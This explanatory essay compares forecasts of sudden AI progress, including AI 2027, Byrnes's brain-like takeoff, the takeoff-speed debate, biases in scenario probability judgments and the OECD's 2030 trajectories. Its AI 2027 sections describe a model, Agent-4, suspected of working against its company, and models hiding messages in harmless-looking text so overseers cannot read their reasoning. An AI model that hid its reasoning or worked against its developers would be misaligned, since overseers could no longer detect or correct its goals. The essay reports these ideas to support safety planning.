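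The method depends on telling good results from bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M₀ solves a hard problem 20% of the time. In ten independent attempts it will succeed at least once on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of such problems, and a perfect checker will pick out the successes for M₁ to learn from. If the checker also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, then out of 100 attempts it will accept 20 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 44% of the training material will be wrong. Early versions of the method therefore worked best in easily checked fields such as mathematics and programming. In the story, models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work that the method succeeds at many other tasks. METR's staff found in late 2026 that models still did poorly where work needed judgment, so this part of the breakthrough may not come soon.

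These advances make Agent-3 a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because other parts of research become bottlenecks. Agent-2 had already tripled the pace in January, so by the story's own figures the breakthroughs speed up research only modestly.

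Most of the acceleration comes later, as AI systems take over more of the research. The pace reaches 10 times the human rate in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. If each rate holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes nearly five years of ordinary algorithmic progress between the start of March and the end of August. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

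### Where the story divides

The named branches, "race" and "slowdown", start in October 2027, seven months after the breakthroughs. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-4, and its safety researchers suspect the model of working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it in the race ending and makes the opposite choice in the slowdown ending.

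Both endings therefore assume that the breakthroughs have already happened. A planner can compare them to see what difference the committee's decision might make, but neither shows what would happen if neuralese failed.

The two endings also came about differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and then scrapped it and started again. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and this process led them to the race. They then wrote the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, looking for the path most likely to leave humans in control. The team chose the race for its plausibility and the slowdown for its outcome, which is a reason not to treat the two as equally likely. They didn't intend the slowdown as a recommendation, though they think its central choice is the better one.

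They considered a future without neuralese only in an explanatory box. Models might instead think in artificial languages that people find hard to read, or developers might train them to make their English reasoning look nice, and they might learn to hide messages in harmless-looking text. The team also accepts that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. People would then notice much more easily if the systems were misaligned, meaning they had goals their developers didn't intend, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

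That last possibility deserved its own scenario variant. In the story, the case against Agent-4 rests on indirect signs, including alarms from a detection method prone to false positives, and the less worried side argues that the evidence is inconclusive. If the committee could have read Agent-4's reasoning, it might have had direct evidence before it voted. Neuralese adds little to the speed of research in *AI 2027*, so its main effect may be on how much of the AI's reasoning people can see.

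### Objections and later dates

One critic argued soon after publication that useful neuralese would need an advance at least as large as the transformer. The critic didn't accept the explanation about hardware costs, because researchers at the leading companies could see their models failing at the kinds of task where recurrence should help. If the models were still writing out their reasoning, the critic thought, the companies probably didn't know how to do without it. Another objection was that neuralese would add less than it seems to, because existing models can already reuse much of their earlier working.

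In the exchange with the first critic, one of the story's authors proposed a test that did not depend on neuralese: whether METR's time horizons would level off or grow at least fourfold within a year. He agreed that he would move his own dates much later if the growth faltered. The longest horizon was then a little over an hour, and by May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. This shows that the author was right about the pace, but it doesn't settle whether the critic was right about neuralese.

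Forecasters also disagree about whether companies will adopt neuralese. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that language models will still reason in text in 2027, with most breakthroughs in areas such as memory and staying on task. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the contrary view that every company would adopt neuralese if it brought much better performance, once developers had dealt with the immediate problems in behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's jump in ability without written reasoning doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted neuralese, because a model can get better at this without recurrence.

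The March 2027 date depends much more on METR's trend than on neuralese. The team combined time horizons with estimates of the gap between METR's tasks and real work. They calculated that if growth kept speeding up, models could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human years. titotal (2025), a computational physicist writing under a pen name, examined the code behind this forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns the model's inadequately justified use of superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

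A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the horizon is one hour in April 2025 and doubles every four months. It reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year, after eleven doublings, or 44 months, in December 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the eleven doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months,

which moves the date to July 2027. On this second curve the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Both curves start with the same doubling time, so early data can hardly tell them apart.

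The team released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but left most unresolved. The team replied that their model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support or to match existing data before anyone based decisions on it. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the challenge but objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. A planner can accept both positions by using the model to compare assumptions without relying on any single date it produces.

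In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that their median for a superhuman coder had moved a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that, at publication, 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and their medians had been somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than into the past. In December they corrected a graph of the expected growth in time horizons because they had made a mistake in producing the original curve.

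METR's 2026 figures suggest that the original date was too early. Going from 16 hours in May 2026 to a working year by March 2027 would take seven doublings in ten months, or one about every six weeks, whereas horizons were recently doubling in a little under four months. Mythos Preview's true horizon may have been well above 16 hours, but even a start of 100 hours would require more than four doublings. These horizons are also measured at 50% reliability, an easier standard than the story's 80%. The figures don't settle the question, because the team was very unsure how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need.

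Kokotajlo also gave a rough probability for a breakthrough as a separate event. A comment in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes him as suggesting "maybe like 8%/yr" for an advance, such as neuralese or continual learning, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. A comment in *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* dates this estimate to 28 July. If the yearly chance stays at 8%, the chance of at least one such advance is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%, over five years and 57% over ten. The figure was a quick guess, but it is easier to plan with than the story because a planner can put it directly into the formula for an unconditional forecast and can lower it without changing anything else.

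### A breakthrough from outside the trend

Byrnes expects "foom" (slang for a sudden rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence) to begin with a new learning algorithm that resembles the one in the human brain. Progress in language models hardly matters in his storyline.

Byrnes starts from the belief, which he doesn't defend in the essay, that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He says the world should find out quite soon whether it is true. He argues that a better algorithm exists, because people's brains run one. It is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and evolution changed it little after humans and chimpanzees separated. People then used it, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so Byrnes thinks researchers still have an important algorithm to discover.

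He guesses that AI of human ability and speed would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming card provides, even for training. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computing developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take no more than 2 × 10²². *AI 2027* gives its Agent-1 a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200,000 times that limit.

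The suddenness comes from another premise, that little work remains once the new approach does anything impressive. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but helps them little beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to a skilled human's level was hard, but making it superhuman then took little extra work. Once the basic algorithm worked, developers of a brain-like system could likewise improve it by adding neurons, running it faster and making more copies.

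He therefore expects at most about two years between the time when the approach seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. A single training run might even pass both points in the same week. Nor does he need AI systems to improve themselves, which sets him apart from most people who expect a fast rise. He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

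rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improvement.

In *AI 2027*, improvement keeps getting harder, but automated researchers increase research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes's storyline instead has the difficulty drop sharply, so ordinary effort is enough.

Outsiders would see very little beforehand. Byrnes says that shortly before superintelligence, the approach would be about as prominent as probabilistic programming, which has a few good benchmark results, some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but which most people in AI ignore. An early version might be making money in robotics, but he doubts that anybody would release a general product before superintelligence, because engineers could achieve more by improving the system. He thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he stresses that nobody knows.

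### Replies to Byrnes

The first commenter on the essay disputes the short gap. The commenter expects a weaker version of the new approach to come first, and developers to combine it with language models and run it in the huge data centres they already have. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to build a system that automated much of AI research. Even a simple approach can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to get this far.

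The commenter also reads the history of Go differently, estimating that each tenfold increase in computing moved a program up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, the climb of 5.5 standard deviations from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would have taken roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI that is reaching the level of top humans, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same climb would then take about 4.6 tenfold increases (5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times as much computing. A small group could not make that climb quickly or unnoticed unless it also found much better algorithms.

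Another argument is that evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations. Researchers who found them one at a time would get slightly better AI after each. Byrnes answered that a partial system would still do nothing that language models couldn't do, so nobody would be impressed until it was almost complete. He may be right, but his answer makes the claim very hard to test, because slow progress in brain-like AI would look the same whether the approach was failing or nearly finished.

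A far better algorithm also may not exist. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that they share a limit that a new design may not remove. The transformer greatly improved on the LSTM, but mostly at large scale, whereas Byrnes expects a breakthrough that needs very little computing. In July 2026 he added that the long series of improvements in language models came from their reliance on data and computing, so he doesn't expect brain-like AI to need a similar series.

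The cost of computing supports one part of his story. Another comment puts the computing a human brain does in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many groups could afford it if they had the algorithm. The same commenter gave about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years even if progress in language models fizzled out. That estimate covers every alternative, including Byrnes's.

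### The older dispute about takeoff

Both storylines draw on a debate, older than modern language models, about whether AI takeoff would be gradual or sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradual side to the economist Robin Hanson, whose arguments Paul Christiano revisited and extended in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that takeoff would be sudden.

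Christiano's main argument was that if a much better method would be enormously profitable, many people will look for it, and somebody will probably find and use a worse version first. Developers can also use AI's speed and large numbers of copies to make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level, so these advantages would raise the trend early and couldn't all arrive at once. Yudkowsky thought that human brains and institutions were so inefficient that AI would become much better than people at AI research and then improve itself very quickly. He also expected superintelligence to come from a small group, an idea Christiano called "improbable and crazy".

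Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the small group but thinks he puts too much weight on self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is that good at AI research, it will already be that good at nearly everything else. He concedes to Christiano that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier, but he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. AI Impacts' historical research also supports Christiano here, though it can't rule out an exception.

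Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth of about 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling needs growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%.

The test is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the world economy grows by 3%, 3%, 10% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The takeoff would count as sudden because output would have risen by only 52% over the first four years, even though two years of extraordinary growth would have given people warning. *AI 2027* would probably count as sudden too, because only nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. Yet the story resembles Christiano's picture in other ways, with a large industry, huge investment and steps that build on one another. A planner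 who hears only that a forecaster expects a "gradual" takeoff can't tell whether the word refers to the technology or the economy.

Output is also a late measure, because statisticians publish it after the event and it leaves out AI systems used only inside a company until they affect the wider economy. It would be awkward to use after a catastrophe, when someone would have to decide how to value what the AI systems produced for themselves.

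### What a planner would watch

| | *AI 2027* | Byrnes | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sign | AI speeds up research inside leading companies | An obscure algorithm does impressive work without imitating people | AI raises growth across the economy |
| Likely developers | A few companies with huge data centres | One of many small groups | A large industry |
| Time available | About nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Zero to two years | A full four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |

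In *AI 2027*, a planner who waits for public products loses much of the available time. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March but releases only a weaker version, in July. The UK's AI Security Institute gets no early access, because its agreement with the company covers models only before external release. A warning threshold for this storyline therefore has to cover internal use, including how much of AI research is automated. A second threshold could be the first leading model whose developers can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. The intended response might be to restrict the model's internal use until they have another reliable way to check its goals.

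Neither threshold would help much in Byrnes's storyline, because the developers might not be a leading company and might never use the system internally before it became superintelligent. Governments that monitor large data centres would also learn little, since he expects tens of thousands of groups to have enough computing power. The warning sign he describes is an algorithm that doesn't learn by imitation but does useful intellectual work that language models cannot. Once it appears, a planner might have two years or no time at all. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to develop safety methods and testing procedures for such systems now, while the approach still looks irrelevant.

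## What a named scenario does to judged probability

A detailed storyline such as *AI 2027* helps planners think about a breakthrough, but it can also change how likely the breakthrough seems to them. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, illness and politics. They have found that people underestimate the probability of causes that aren't listed for them and overestimate the probability of causes that are described well.

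### Causes missing from the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

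People who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave 23% to "all other problems" when they should have given it 61%.

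Experienced mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake, giving the last branch about half the probability it should have had. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when it was presented as two branches.

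Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. A reader who sees four AI breakthroughs in a government report may reasonably trust that its experts considered others and dismissed them. But if the experts chose the four because they made good scenarios, the reader will underestimate the rest.

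### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

Two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. One of their experiments tested for it in professional forecasters.

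In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul were split into two groups and asked to estimate a probability. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The estimate was more than three times as high when the scenario included a cause, although requiring a second event cannot raise the true probability.

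The forecasters also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but gave 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. Their estimates averaged 2.2% when the question named no cause and 3.1% when it said an earthquake in California caused the flood.

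Different people answered the two versions of each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might have learned something from the longer question and sensibly raised the estimate. In that case the lower estimate was the mistaken one, and the longer question partly corrected it. This can't explain the results of another experiment, in which 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the students saw both questions, 65% gave a higher figure for the second.

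Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher first figure pulls up their estimate of the second. When people judge a scenario branch this way, they give too little weight to the probability of entering it. Suppose continual learning has a 10% chance of arriving within five years and would then have a 60% chance of leading to superhuman coders. The whole scenario has a probability of 6%, but readers of a good account of it will mostly think about the 60%.

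They also found that naming a cause tends to raise the judged probability of an action most reliably when the cause explains the action well, seems fairly likely, and would not otherwise have come to mind. Scenario writers look for causes with these features.

Stories can also make people neglect the many other ways to reach the same outcome. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a breakthrough could come by any of ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The five-step story will probably seem much more convincing, because each of its steps is likely, while each of the ten routes is unlikely to work.

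Small changes to the question made errors much less common. In the health survey, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A forecaster could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures continual learning arrives, and in how many of those it leads to superhuman coders. This may help less than it did in the survey, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

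### Why descriptions change probabilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probability to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

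Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a breakthrough within five years" has a support of 2 and "no breakthrough" has 8. The judged probability of a breakthrough is 2/10, or 20%. If the question lists continual learning, automated AI research and a new learning algorithm, with a support of 1 each, and "any other breakthrough" with 0.5, the total support for a breakthrough rises to 3.5 and its probability to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the question instead lists several reasons why the old trend might continue, and these raise the support for "no breakthrough" to 14, the probability of a breakthrough falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. The probability changes in both cases even though the lists tell people nothing about AI that they couldn't have worked out before.

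Breaking an event into parts like this is called unpacking. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. If there are only two possibilities, the theory predicts that their judged probabilities will add up to 100%, as they should. With more than two, the total tends to exceed 100%, though less so when people estimate frequencies. Brenner and Koehler (1999) explain that when someone judges one possibility, the others lose support because they are lumped together as "everything else". This raises the judged probability of each possibility, so the total can exceed 100%.

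The number of categories may matter too. People dividing probability among listed categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Equal shares would give a breakthrough 50% if the list had only "breakthrough" and "no breakthrough", but 80% if "breakthrough" were split into four kinds.

Later experiments don't all agree with support theory. Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking a category into untypical examples lowered its judged probability, perhaps because people then thought about the category too narrowly. A planner who illustrated "an AI breakthrough" with an example most readers found bizarre might therefore make breakthroughs in general seem less likely. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reported that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to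 the train.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 8% a year covered several possible breakthroughs at once. Support theory predicts he would have given a higher total if asked about each one separately. The theory doesn't establish which total would be more accurate.

### Tetlock's experts and the case for scenarios

Many scenario planners recommend scenarios because people tend to neglect unfamiliar possibilities. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher and scenario planner, argued that the method works partly by using the conjunction fallacy to counter overconfidence. Managers are usually too sure of their forecasts. A coherent story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it otherwise would, so they consider a wider range of outcomes.

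Schoemaker is right about the overconfidence. Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts almost always calculated probabilities as if their own worldview were correct. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that no new learning algorithm is close, and gives a breakthrough a 1% chance if that view is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, but an expert who ignores the chance of being wrong will report 1%. A scenario in which the expert's view is wrong could correct this.

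Tetlock tried scenario exercises on his experts, with much less encouraging results. They judged how likely various futures were for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. Some experts specialized in the country concerned and others in different parts of the world. Exactly one of the outcomes for each country had to occur, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals were higher after the experts had broken the outcomes down into more detailed scenarios.

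The scenario exercises most affected the experts who were usually better at forecasting. Tetlock called them "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas, and contrasted them with "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Econlib (2006) calls the exercises a "fascinating exception" to the foxes' usual advantage. Foxes were more willing to take each story seriously, so they raised the probabilities of too many of them, while hedgehogs could dismiss the stories that didn't fit their theory. Elsewhere in the study, openness helped the foxes. When events surprised them, they changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

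Schoemaker's defence therefore holds only for people whose estimates start too low. Suppose the true chance of a breakthrough is 20% and a set of scenarios raises everyone's estimate by 12 percentage points. An executive who began at 3% moves to 15%, much closer to the true figure, but a forecaster who began at 20% moves away from it to 32%. An organisation might reasonably use scenarios to make managers consider a breakthrough for the first time, but it shouldn't take its probabilities from the same workshop.

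Some scenario training may still help forecasters. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, organisers trained some participants in probability and others in developing scenarios. As Collins explains in *Better forecasting*, the scenario training covered assumptions, drivers and best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. That rule guards against the error in Tetlock's exercises.

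Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module that took less than an hour. Over four years, it improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. The module included advice to consider wild cards, but also to start from how often similar events had happened. The study measured only the combined effect of the training, so it can't isolate the effect of considering wild cards. Still, the results suggest that forecasters can consider unlikely events without becoming less accurate, at least when they also learn to check their probabilities.

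### Making the numbers add up

A planner has to change some of a forecaster's probabilities if they add up to more than 100% when only one of the outcomes can happen. Suppose a forecaster answers five separate questions about which major AI breakthrough, if any, will come first in the next five years. Only one can come first, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. They could properly add up to more if the questions asked whether each breakthrough will happen at all, because several could. The answers in the table, which are invented for illustration, add up to 120%, and the other columns give three ways of correcting them.

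| First breakthrough | As judged | Divide all by 1.2 | Subtract 4 points from each | Keep "none" at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 15% | 12.5% | 11% | 8.3% |
| Automated AI research | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6.7% |
| New learning algorithm | 10% | 8.3% | 6% | 5.6% |
| Any other | 8% | 6.7% | 4% | 4.4% |
| None | 75% | 62.5% | 71% | 75% |

Dividing everything by 1.2 assumes that the forecaster exaggerated each answer in the same proportion. Subtracting four points from each answer minimizes the sum of the squared changes. The last method assumes that the answer for "none" is right and divides the remaining 25% among the breakthroughs in proportion to the original answers. The three methods put the probability of at least one breakthrough at 37.5%, 29% and 25%, respectively.

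The choice of method can change a decision. If a precaution costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100 in the continual learning branch, it is worth buying when the branch has a probability above 10%. The probability is above that threshold under the first two methods but not under the third. The third method seems safest here, because the experiments give a specific reason to think that listing breakthroughs raises their total judged probability. A planner could improve on it by asking for the probability of "any breakthrough" before showing anyone the list, and comparing the answer with historical rates.

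There is some evidence that such corrections make forecasts more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a test in which analysts used statistics about fictional tribes to judge which one a person belonged to. Analysts who had just learned a standard method for comparing competing hypotheses did slightly worse than those who hadn't. Unpacking affected both groups. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Some of that gain came from the averaging, and the task had a known right answer, unlike AI forecasts.

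None of the three methods corrects the neglect of unnamed causes. "Any other" remains the least likely kind of breakthrough in every column, though it covers everything the planner didn't think of. In the car experiment, "all other problems" should have been more than three times as large in one of the shortened trees. If the planner triples the original 8% to 24% before sharing out the 25%, "any other" gets 9.8% and continual learning gets 6.1%. Applying a factor from car repairs to AI is only a guess, but even doubling the 8% would make the unnamed breakthrough the most likely of the four. Precautions that would help with any breakthrough, such as monitoring how quickly AI is improving inside companies, would then deserve more of the budget than precautions against any one of the named three.

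## The OECD's four AI trajectories to 2030 and their variants

Planners can avoid probabilities that don't add up by publishing scenarios without any. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, describing four ways AI might develop by 2030 and eight variations on them. It is a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, and does not represent the OECD's official views. The paper draws on evidence available up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts, standard scenario-planning methods and extrapolations of measured trends.

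The four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The OECD scores each on its nine AI capability indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. An earlier OECD assessment put the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every indicator, and Progress Stalls keeps those levels. The table also includes one variant, Forgetful AI.

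| Indicator | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Forgetful AI | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
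| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so robots lag behind in all of them. The variants relax this assumption.

### Forgetful AI and the other variants

Forgetful AI is a variant of Progress Continues in which developers achieve breakthroughs in creativity, vision and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning), but memory and learning advance slowly.

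The AI systems in the parent scenario don't fully achieve continual learning either. They approximate it by processing a very large amount of text at once, keeping databases of key facts and undergoing frequent, automated retraining, which lets them learn on the job to some extent. In Forgetful AI, these substitutes fail because the systems can't reliably find what they need in the stored material. They can carry out tasks with many steps, but they tend to fail when a task requires them to learn and retain something that wasn't in their training data.

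The variant's one weakness, poor memory, lowers three scores by a level each: knowledge, learning and memory; problem solving; and social interaction. Hobbs and colleagues explain that advanced problem solving depends on remembering the context, and social interaction on remembering people. They expect poor memory to limit language too, but leave that score at 4.

The scale is too coarse to show the difference in memory that matters most here. Progress Slows and Forgetful AI both score 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, but for social interaction they score 3 and 2 respectively. The written descriptions attribute the gap to memory, which improves in Progress Slows by less than a full level but enough to give AI systems a steadier persona. The indicator also combines learning with retrieving stored information, at which AI systems already excelled in 2024. Finding out whether developers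 have solved continual learning will require a narrower measure.

Only three of the eight variants change a single score.

| Variant | Parent | Change in scores | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 | Training on specific kinds of reasoning |
| B. Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 | Concentrated work on agents |
| C. Simple robots | Slows | Both physical scores rise to 3 | Unnamed innovations in AI and robotics |
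| D. Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 | AI struggles to learn social information efficiently |
| E. Forgetful AI | Continues | Three scores fall by one | Substitutes for continual learning fail |
| F. Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision and both physical scores fall by one | Physical abilities fall further behind |
| G. Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | Both physical scores rise to 5 | General training methods spread to physical tasks |
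| H. Superintelligence | Accelerates | Both physical scores rise to 5, the rest go above 5 | Breakthroughs, AI research assistance or more scaling |

### Where breakthroughs enter

Every scenario includes an assumption about breakthroughs. In Progress Stalls, existing methods reach their limits and nobody finds an innovation comparable to the transformer. In Progress Slows, new algorithms bring only gradual gains. Progress Continues can result from further work on existing approaches, new breakthroughs, or both. Progress Accelerates combines larger training runs, breakthroughs, and AI systems that increasingly help with AI research.

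Progress Continues therefore already allows for innovations as important as those of the past decade, and a planner who added a separate branch for another advance of that size might count it twice. Hobbs and colleagues list seven major algorithmic advances of recent years, including the transformer, and suggest it may be reasonable to expect another on the transformer's level within five years. They cite an estimate that the transformer supplied more than a tenth of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a much larger share to it based on their experiments. If they are right, the trend depends more on rare discoveries.

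No upward scenario isolates a single breakthrough. Simple Robots comes closest, but the team doesn't identify the innovations behind it. True continual learning appears only in Progress Accelerates, where AI also reaches human level in language, creativity, vision and everything else except physical work. Planners can therefore use the set to examine a shortfall in memory alone, but not a breakthrough in it.

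A planner could build the missing variant by reversing Forgetful AI: starting from Progress Continues, the planner would raise learning and problem solving to 5 and social interaction to 4, and leave the other scores unchanged. These numbers are a guess, since solving continual learning might help other abilities more than failing to solve it would hurt them. The variant would also need a triggering event, such as the first general model that keeps new skills from ordinary use without retraining. The OECD scenarios include no such events. They describe the world in 2030 and the general conditions that led there, so a planner cannot use them to tell when the world has moved from one path to another.

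Each main scenario has a historical analogue. For Progress Stalls it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For Progress Slows it is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had exhausted the easy finds. For Progress Continues it is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades. Moore's law shows that many separate innovations can add up to a steady trend.

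The analogue for Progress Accelerates is DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. This supports the idea that breakthroughs can steepen a trend, but it offers little evidence about AI-assisted research, because cheaper sequencing was not used to design the next sequencing machines. The team picked all four cases to illustrate shapes it had already defined, so they can't show how often each shape occurs. None illustrates a single large jump, such as the one in superconductors in 1987.

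### A curve that reaches infinity without a jump

Hobbs and colleagues also extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030 for seven kinds of task. For software engineering, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and a doubling time of seven months. Each scenario has its own rule for later doublings. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

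The first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third 5.67, and so on. This is the kind of growth that titotal criticised in the *AI 2027* model. Infinitely many doublings again fit into a finite time, here 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months. A curve that starts in October 2025 therefore reaches infinity in August 2031, although it has no discontinuity and each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last.

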